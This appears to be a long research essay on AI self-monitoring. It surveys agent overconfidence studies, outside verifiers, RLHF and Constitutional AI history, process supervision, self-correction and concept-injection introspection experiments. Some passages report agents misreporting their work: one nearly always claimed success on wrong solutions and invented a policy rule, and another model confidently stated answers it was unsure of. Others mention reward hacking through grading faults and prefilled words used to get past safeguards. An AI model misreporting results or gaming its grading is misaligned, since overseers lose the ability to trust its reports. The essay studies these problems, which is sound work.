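Anthropic's study of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, is the best public evidence of how often an agent stops to ask for clarification. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns on the most complex tasks, and humans interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

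Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The reasons for stopping also weaken the inference. In a sample of turns classified by Claude itself, 35 percent of stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21 percent gathered diagnostic information or test results, and 12 percent requested missing passwords or access. Complex tasks create more need for all of these, whether or not the model has any sense of its own reliability. A proper test of calibration would have to show what would have happened if Claude had continued.

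### How well agents judge their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict whether a coding agent built on the same model would succeed at 100 software tasks. One copy of the model made its prediction before the work began. Another made it after reviewing the finished patch (the proposed code change), and a third was told to look for bugs in the patch before predicting. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, what the ordinary reviewers predicted, and how well each kind of prediction separated successes from failures, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

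| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Average estimate after review (%) | AUROC before work | AUROC after review | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, as Barkan and colleagues had found earlier models to be. Seeing the patch didn't help the ordinary reviewers and may have misled them, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model gave a 45 percent chance of success before the work began, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed.

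Reviewers rated 72 percent of failing patches at 70 percent or higher after an ordinary review, but only 45 percent after a bug hunt. The three agents failed 72 of every 100 tasks on average, so a company that accepted every patch with such a rating would let through about 52 faulty patches per 100 tasks after an ordinary review and about 32 after a bug hunt.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the agent was working, which a builder could in principle use to decide when to stop a failing run. GPT's and Claude's confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it did so in both successful and failed runs. Claude's fell slightly further on tasks it eventually solved.

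The reviewers in this experiment couldn't run tests, though a working coding agent normally can, and all three models now have successors. Rabanser and colleagues cover 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer service tasks, and asked for its confidence when it finished. Recent models, especially Claude, were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. The ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

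Rabanser and colleagues think the progress in calibration suggests deliberate training. That is plausible, but higher accuracy alone would also improve an overconfident model's calibration, and the GAIA results roughly fit that explanation.

They also found that agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. This inconsistency limits any forecast made before the work starts. If an agent solves a task half the time, its best forecast is 50 percent. A useful warning therefore has to come from something that happens during the run.

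Agents seem to have particular trouble when nothing in their environment signals a mistake. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business management software. The software returned an error if the agent used a wrong field name, but usually accepted a poor decision or a breach of company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge. The paper suggests that training on code taught the agent to consider a task finished once its program ran.

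Even the models that check themselves unprompted have this weakness to some degree. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Buying reliability from outside the model

A builder can get the same rise from 37 to 82 percent by having a test suite, a second model or a person catch 80 percent of the errors. If builders rely on these outside checks, the demand for reliable agents would do little to produce self-monitoring.

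Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic, even though the company advertises self-checking. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described a system in which one agent builds software and another judges it. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of the post, quotes it as saying that making a separate evaluator sceptical is "far more tractable" than making an agent critical of its own work. The guide to Claude Fable 5 likewise says that separate verifiers, which start without the job's history, tend to outperform self-critique.

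These verifiers can be copies of the agent's own model. The product as a whole then checks itself, but the copy doing the checking processes the work like text from any other source, so it doesn't need to monitor its own state.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with outside checking across 37 open models and nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured the benefit of a verifier as

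verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73 percent, a gain of 13 points over the model alone. If the verifier instead accepts 36 of the wrong answers, 54 of the 90 accepted answers are right, or 60 percent, and there is no gain.

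Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having models in other families check them. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. This supports the objection, but the comparison may understate the value of self-checking. The researchers searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families. They suspect that the newer models gained little from a second check because they had already checked their work while solving the problem, although counting phrases is a crude way to establish this. If they are right, the experiment measures only what an additional check contributes.

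Builders with records of past successes and failures can also correct some kinds of overconfidence without retraining the model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical rescaling of the ordinary reviewer's estimates reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while hunting for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. But rescaling can't make a reviewer better at telling good patches from bad ones, so with an AUROC of 0.58 the corrected estimates would be little help in deciding which patch to inspect.

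Other outside methods predict success without asking the agent. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts it from the model, the software around it and features of the task, with meaningful accuracy on unseen tasks. Some of those features come from the task's test cases and correct solution. A benchmark designer has both, but a customer with a new problem usually has no solution and may have no tests.

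### Where outside checks fall short

Outside checks can be expensive. According to Nextpoint's *Article Review*, which summarises a commentary on Anthropic's engineering post, a single agent produced unusable software for $9, while a system of three agents produced a polished product for $200. The comparison doesn't isolate the cost of checking, because the systems also differed in other ways. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary review cost 23 cents per patch and a bug hunt 52 cents. That is cheap for a patch that would take an engineer an hour, but the cost adds up if an agent needs a check at every step. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a check that uses 20,000 output tokens costs 80 cents, so checking 100 steps would cost $80.

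Self-checking and separate verification both use tokens, so the price per token favours neither. But the agent already has the task and its own work in context, while a separate verifier must read both from scratch. Self-assessment saves the most money when builders can use it to pick out the few results that need an expensive check. This requires good metacognitive sensitivity, and the agents in the table above would save their builders very little this way.

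Many tasks also have no test suite. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes coding agents that plan, act, test and review in a loop until they meet a goal, and notes that this works only if a program can measure the stopping condition, as with "load the page in under a second" but not "improve the user experience". Anthropic observes that software, which accounted for nearly half of the agent activity in its study, is unusually easy to test, while verifying an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Builders who expand into other fields will often lose their easiest outside check, which gives them a stronger reason to want self-assessment. But the agent that put LED boards in the fridge shows that training on code may produce little of it.

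Verifiers may also share the agent's errors. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge patches from their own and other companies' models, and the judges were overconfident in every pairing. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87 percent of cases, but that prediction was right in only 13 percent of those cases. A builder who buys a verifier from a different company may therefore get less independence than expected. This is a good argument for tests and human review rather than self-assessment, because an agent checking its own work has all the same blind spots.

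A better argument for self-assessment is that an agent may have information that its output leaves out. When Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, a person reading only the answer couldn't tell. A builder could look for the doubt by having a second model read the agent's reasoning or by running a classifier on the agent's activations. But customers often can't see the reasoning or the activations, so training the agent to mention its doubt would be simpler for them.

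Internal and external checking are also less separate in practice, because a coding agent often decides for itself when to run the tests, call a verifier or ask a person. To decide well, it needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Fixed rules can help, for example by sending every refund above $500 to a manager, but they can't identify a $40 refund that an agent has misunderstood.

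## Self-critique and feedback methods that began in safety research

Safety researchers began working early on problems where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define, because much of what they want from AI, such as honesty, is like this. For example, a person reading a conversation can often tell that an agent has misunderstood a refund request, but no program can do so reliably. Some of the methods these researchers developed became standard in the industry, and several have models criticise their own work. Over the same years, other researchers built similar methods to improve test scores.

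### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a score to maximise. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which looked better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to earn as much predicted reward as it could. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R_A and R_B, its predicted probability that the person prefers A is

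P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will pick A. If the person picks B, training raises B's reward relative to A's. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. With about an hour of comparisons, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in a formula.

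Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, stated both a practical aim and a safety aim. The practical aim was to train systems on the many useful tasks, such as cleaning a table, whose goals nobody knows how to write down exactly. The safety aim was to address the problem of AI alignment, since a system that pursues a badly written goal can act against its users' wishes. They cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two earlier papers, and describe their main contribution as making that approach work with large neural networks.

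Applying the method to language took longer. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that a prototype from mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and that OpenAI completed its first project with language models in 2019. By then the method was becoming known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI later used it in its products, including ChatGPT, and it became a common final step in building an assistant. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), preference rewards were feasible for DeepSeek-R1 only after earlier stages had made its reasoning solid.

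In 2023, researchers at Stanford University simplified preference training with DPO. They kept the formula above but replaced the reward model's score with a quantity calculated from the language model itself:

R = β × log(probability of the response now / its probability before this training)

The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The formula then gives a 53 percent chance that a person prefers the first response, so training keeps widening the gap between the two probabilities. DPO also needs no new responses during training, which made preference training much cheaper for small teams.

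Preference training lets developers reward behavior that only a reader can judge, such as admitting that one step of an argument is shaky, but it doesn't require a model to monitor anything. If the people comparing answers prefer confident ones, the model will learn to sound confident.

### Models as critics of their own answers

People can reward good answers only if they can tell which answers are good. Someone who has skimmed a long story may prefer the summary that reads better, even if it is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried to help such judges find flaws. They fine-tuned models to write summaries, criticize them and improve them, using examples written by people. In one case, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism corrected this to a video game.

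Saunders and colleagues wanted to help people supervise AI on tasks too difficult to judge unaided, a goal known as scalable oversight. People who saw a model's criticisms of summaries found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. When other people had deliberately written misleading summaries, assisted readers found the planted flaw 50 percent more often.

Because the same model wrote and criticised the summaries, the experiment also tested self-monitoring. Larger models criticised their own summaries better and could use the criticisms to improve them, while small models showed no improvement. The researchers then compared models' ability to detect a flawed answer with their ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two closed as models grew, so even large models may detect errors that they don't describe.

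Six months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used self-critique to reduce the need for human judges. The Anthropic team gave a helpful model requests designed to bring out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told the model to criticise its answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrite it. After four rounds on each of 182,831 requests, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model picked the less harmful of two answers, and its choices replaced human ones in preference training, though people still judged helpfulness.

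Bai and colleagues listed four motives. They wanted to use AI to help supervise other AI, train an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging the question, make the rules behind a model's behaviour easier to see, and avoid collecting new human labels whenever those rules changed. A product team with no interest in safety could want to avoid collecting new labels just as much.

Constitutional AI trains less self-monitoring than its procedure suggests. The fine-tuning examples pair a request with a revised answer and leave out the critique, so the model learns to answer better the first time rather than to check what it has written. The critiques may not have been necessary for producing the examples. Large models wrote about equally harmless revisions without critiques, and the critiques they did write were often inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept the critique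 step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

The second stage, in which a model supplies the preferences, has been easier to reuse. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using another DeepSeek model to judge the preference pairs behind R1's helpfulness rewards. The judge compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. Machine judges are cheaper than people, so developers have a reason to use them even without a safety motive.

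### From checking answers to checking steps

Another line of work began with the stated aim of improving scores. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that language models had no mechanism for correcting their own mistakes, so one error could ruin a solution. At OpenAI, they trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was right, using only final answers to label solutions as right or wrong. The first model then wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Performance began to fall with more than 400 solutions, because a wider search produced more wrong solutions that could get high scores from the verifier.

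A verifier trained on final answers can also learn to approve bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore had people label individual steps, which is called process supervision. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give only 0.27.

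Choosing among 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions, this verifier picked a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two verifiers had learned from different sets of solutions, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of training on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the smaller amount of feedback used in the earlier work.

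Lightman and colleagues wanted more reliable models, but they also supported process supervision on safety grounds. It rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas rewarding results can favour any method that reaches the answer, including exploiting a fault in the grading. Safety methods sometimes lower performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Process supervision raised performance, so Lightman and colleagues describe it as having a "negative alignment tax" and hope that this will encourage developers to adopt it.

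The performance and safety lines of research shared staff. Cobbe, Kosaraju and John Schulman worked on both verifier papers, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had also worked on learning from preferences and on self-critique. This overlap within a single team makes it hard to attribute process supervision to one motive.

Neither verifier is an example of self-monitoring, because a separate model does the checking. But developers can use step-by-step scores to train the model that writes the solutions, as in one version of S²R.

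Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) rates a step by the share of continuations from it that reach the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, then looks for steps where the verifier's confidence drops. Forecasters of AI progress soon counted process supervision as a capability technique. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it as a "post-training enhancement" and estimates that it has an advantage of about 8 percent over answer-based supervision. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites process supervision in support of a program that checks arithmetic and citations in answers to financial questions.

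### Better reasoning without a safety aim

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, has a model write out its reasoning on many questions and keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer. When the model fails, it gets the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. Developers then fine-tune the model on both sets and repeat the process. As in later reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reasoning the model learns from is selected by whether it reaches the correct answer.

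STaR also has the weakness that process supervision was meant to fix. On yes-or-no questions, about half of all guesses are right, so a lot of poor reasoning gets through the filter. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, adds that STaR's focus on accuracy often makes calibration much worse.

Two methods from March 2023 needed no training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompted a model to answer, comment on its answer and revise it, up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. In conversation, people preferred GPT-4's revised replies, and its score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent. But the gain in mathematics was at most 0.2 points, because the models rarely identified their errors. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on its own solutions 94 percent of the time.

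In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent receives a signal from its surroundings, such as whether it completed a task, and writes a note on what went wrong to use in its next attempt. The paper reports gains of up to 22 points on household tasks in a text game, 20 on factual questions and 11 on programming. Because the signal shows when the agent has failed, the agent only needs to work out why.

Researchers also began using these methods to make models more capable. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a way to get better answers by using more computation after training.

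### When self-correction made answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how models performed when they had to find their own errors without outside help. They prompted each model to answer, review its answer and answer again. For comparison, they repeated the test with an answer key that stopped the process as soon as the model was right. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

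| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key made such a difference because it kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed correct mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, which is a failure of monitoring in the strict sense.

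"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" offers explanations for some earlier successes. Reflexion's gains on factual questions had depended on feedback about which answers were right. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score on one writing task from 44 to 67 percent, but its first prompt described the task less fully than its later ones. With full instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8 percent on its first attempt and 75.1 percent after revision. In mathematics, two rounds of debate between copies of a model, which used nine responses in all, scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote among nine answers scored 88.2 percent.

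Training taught models to correct their own answers after prompting had failed to do so. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) first reports the same problem in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a second attempt at competition mathematics, the model corrected 4.6 percent of its answers but changed 15.8 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent. Fine-tuning on successful corrections, as in STaR, didn't help. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on wrong answers paired with right ones, and added pairs in which both answers were right, it stopped changing its answers altogether.

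Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because a model can earn the reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe, a method from Kumar and colleagues, has two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so the model still has real mistakes to correct. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. In one example, the trained model first gave 1 as the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7, then corrected it to 3.

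Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on mathematics. The original model's score fell 11.2 points on its second attempt, so the trained model's score rose by about 4.4. The gain is modest, but they believed it was the first clearly positive result without outside feedback. They cite Saunders and colleagues as an example of learning from human revisions, and set out to avoid the need for people.

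Huang and colleagues' finding accurately describes what prompting alone could do in 2023, but it no longer describes the best models. Reinforcement learning on correct answers has since produced models that revise as they work, and the developers of current agents warn customers against asking for redundant checks. Still, the weak self-checking that Lu and colleagues measured in 2025 suggests that the underlying difficulty persists.

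### Which of these methods would have arrived anyway

Process supervision seems the least necessary of these methods. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a reward model that scored individual steps, and the model still checked its work and backtracked. This shows that a developer can do without process supervision, but not that it was useless to other developers.

Theory also supports this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from results requires more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step solution could require 400 times as much data. Still, the theorem gives developers a reason to improve their algorithms before paying for more labels.

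The negative alignment tax supports the same conclusion. If a safer method also performs better, a team that cares only about performance has a reason to invent it. Cobbe's verifiers were already close to such a method, since they gave a score after every token, though they learned these scores from final answers alone. The 2023 paper's most lasting product may be its test set, 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside from a larger collection. These became MATH-500, which researchers have since used to measure much of the progress in reasoning.

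Self-critique was probably only a little harder to replace. Besides the system by Saunders and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues list three others from 2022 that learned to revise text or programs. Their own method, Self-Refine, required only a capable model and three prompts. Without safety research, self-critique would likely have arrived within a year or so, although fewer people might have asked whether models leave known flaws unmentioned. Companies had less reason to invent a written constitution for a model's conduct, but a constitution concerns which values a model follows more than how it tracks its own work.

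### The dispute over human feedback

Preference training is harder to dismiss, because nearly every later assistant has gone through it. Some people in the safety community think safety researchers sped up commercial AI by developing preference training. Christiano replied to them in a 2023 essay with an argument that has four main premises.

The first is that safety research needed the method. Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, depend on the same method. Before 2017, many researchers thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, so they needed a working version before they could study its deeper faults. Critics answer that the method may hide those faults, since a model can learn to avoid visibly bad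 behavior while still causing harm that evaluators miss. Christiano accepts that this can happen, but points out that researchers can still train models without human feedback or with deliberately weak judges, and study how those models fail.

The second premise is that human feedback added little commercial value at the time. Christiano argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic replied that RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from the much less popular GPT-3. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's popularity to its chat format, its easy access and the public's ignorance of how far models had already come.

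Two OpenAI models provide a rough test. The company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the responses that people had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. But the two may have learned from different text, and because both used human ratings, comparing them can't show what a model would be like without human feedback. Critics also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently launched without RLHF and behaved so badly that one critic called it "economically unviable". Another participant blamed its behavior on poor training data.

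The third premise is that someone else would have done the work once it mattered commercially. The critic objected that no other capability-focused company built its own human feedback system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano thought Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. The critic did not accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety.

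Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work had no net effect, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters. That is right, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits. If a method arrives two years early, safety researchers have that extra time to study it, but companies also have longer to sell it.

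The fourth premise is that holding back would also have done harm, because people would have underestimated what AI could do and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. A commenter replied that the delay would still be worthwhile if people used it to decide not to rush. The premise therefore depends on how governments and companies would have used the extra time, which can't be determined from evidence about training methods.

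The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their language suggested. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while the critic put it at 8 to 16 weeks. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. All of these are rough guesses about the pace of AI in general.

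Given the earlier work on learning from ratings and the commercial demand for usable chatbots, preference training would more likely have arrived a few years late than never. For self-monitoring, it matters more what developers would have used in the meantime, which was probably fine-tuning on good examples. Such examples can show a model how to admit doubt, but preference pairs can also teach it that a confident wrong answer is worse than an honest uncertain one. Safety researchers may therefore have given developers an early and convenient way to train models to be candid. Developers would still have the method if those researchers stopped work now, because it is public, cheap and already used by companies with little interest in safety.

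## Which stage of training produces introspection

Preference training may also have had an unintended effect. In an open model with a published copy from each training stage, the copy from after preference training was the first that could detect, better than chance, whether somebody had tampered with its activations. Researchers disagree about whether this ability counts as introspection and how much of it survives stricter tests.

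### Concept injection

A model can imitate human descriptions of inner life, so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put a known state into the model and checked whether its report matched that state.

To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words:

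v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words)

Here h is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the layer passes on. In a separate conversation, Lindsey then added a multiple of this pattern to the activations while the model was reading a question and writing its answer:

h → h + α × v(bread)

In the conversation, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection strength α had to be moderate. If it was too low, the model usually reported nothing, and if it was too high, the model talked only about the injected concept or produced garbled text.

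Detecting an injection is harder than naming the injected concept, because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. The prompt doesn't show whether an injection has taken place, so a model can answer correctly more often than chance only if its answer depends on its activations. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept. A model that wrote "amphitheaters", called this odd and only then reported an injection did not pass, because it could have been reacting to its own text.

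With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. This is a best case, since Lindsey tried many layers and strengths and reported the most effective combination. None of the Claude models on the market at the time claimed an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. A model with a true false alarm rate of 3 percent would produce no false alarms in 100 trials only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably below 3 percent.

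The result depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of that concept.

Another experiment tested a more natural use of the same kind of access. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the pattern for "bread" only after the inserted word, did not have this effect. The model was apparently comparing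 the word with a record of what it had been about to say.

Developers have a practical reason to want that comparison, because people sometimes plant words in a model's answer to get around its safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to resist this, and Lindsey suggests that checking earlier activations could help a model detect it. If so, safety training might directly encourage one form of introspection, but Lindsey did not test this. The experiment also worked best at an earlier layer than the first experiment did, so the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

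### What Claude's variants show about training

Base models often claimed to detect injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance on the injection test once Lindsey subtracted these false alarms. Something in post-training therefore matters for detecting injections.

Lindsey also tested variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. If that emphasis produced introspection, these variants should have lacked the ability. Some variants produced many false alarms, but those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported injections significantly more often when one had occurred than when none had. Some older Claude models tended to decline the exercise, and their variants without refusals did better.

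A strong emphasis on harmlessness and honesty seems unnecessary for introspection, though it may help prevent false claims. The comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because Anthropic trained the variants by a different process and outsiders can't inspect either version. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, but among the other models performance did not closely follow capability.

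### Following one model through its training

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, were better able to separate the stages because they used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released copies of the model saved after text prediction, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. Lindsey is a co-author and the work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, so it is more a follow-up to the original experiment than an independent check on it.

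The base model often reported injections that had not happened, and supervised fine-tuning did not fix this. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero while the model still reported some of the real injections, so the ability was present before the final reinforcement learning stage.

To find out what about DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues repeated it on a small scale. They trained a limited set of added weights on 5,000 of OLMo's preference pairs and varied one thing at a time. Unless noted, these runs started from the fine-tuned model. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and how often the model both detected an injection and named the right concept.

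| Training | Detections minus false alarms (points) | Detected and named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| Official DPO | +9.8 | 3.5 |
| Small-scale DPO | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| DPO without reference to the starting model | +12.8 | 5.8 |
| A different method of learning from pairs | +14.3 | 6.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses only | −13.5 | 4.6 |
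| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 | 1.0 |

A score below zero means the model claimed to detect injections more often when there were none than when there were. Garbled answers may contribute to this, because the language model that did the grading counted them as failures to detect.

Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses did not help the model introspect, even though DPO used the same responses. A second method that also compares better responses with worse ones worked as well as DPO, so the effect does not depend on DPO's particular formula. Macar and colleagues conclude that the contrast between responses is the main cause.

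The last two rows show that the preferences must consistently favour better responses. With random preferences, the ability disappeared, even though the formula and the pairs of responses were the same. Reversed preferences made the model worse than before. Nobody, including Macar and colleagues, has identified what the model learns from the better responses that improves its ability to detect injections.

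The base version of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, claimed to detect an injection in roughly 40 percent of trials with one and 42.3 percent of trials without one. The post-trained version detected about 38 percent of injections and produced no false alarms. This suggests that post-training barely changed how often Gemma reported real injections but gave it the ability to say no when there was none.

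However, DPO alone does not explain Gemma's result. When Macar and colleagues applied it to Gemma's base model, their best run scored only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished version. With the value of DPO's constant β that had worked best on OLMo, Gemma scored −4.9. Google's post-training must include other data or stages that contribute to the ability. The evidence that preference training is the decisive stage therefore comes mostly from OLMo, in which the ability is weak.

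### Whether the preferences had to concern safety

OLMo's preference data cover eight domains, including safety, so Macar and colleagues could remove one domain at a time or train on one alone. The table shows detections minus false alarms, which came to +14.4 with all eight domains.

| Domain | Score without it | Score with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +11.5 | +3.8 |
| Language-processing tasks | +11.1 | +6.5 |
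| Instruction following | +11.6 | +10.5 |
| General | +13.1 | +11.9 |
| Code | +14.2 | +8.3 |
| Mathematics | +12.7 | +7.8 |
| Science | +11.9 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual | +8.3 | +14.9 |

Leaving out the safety pairs made about as much difference as leaving out the instruction-following pairs. Used alone, the safety pairs were the least effective, with a score barely above zero given its margin of error of 2.7 points either way. The multilingual pairs alone worked as well as the whole collection.

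Macar and colleagues write in their main text that every domain is sufficient to produce introspection, but in their results caption that no single domain is. The numbers fit the main text better, except perhaps for the safety domain. Either way, the experiment does not support the idea that models learn to introspect by learning to be harmless. A company that used preference training only to improve its model's code and translations could produce introspection by accident.

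### What post-training builds

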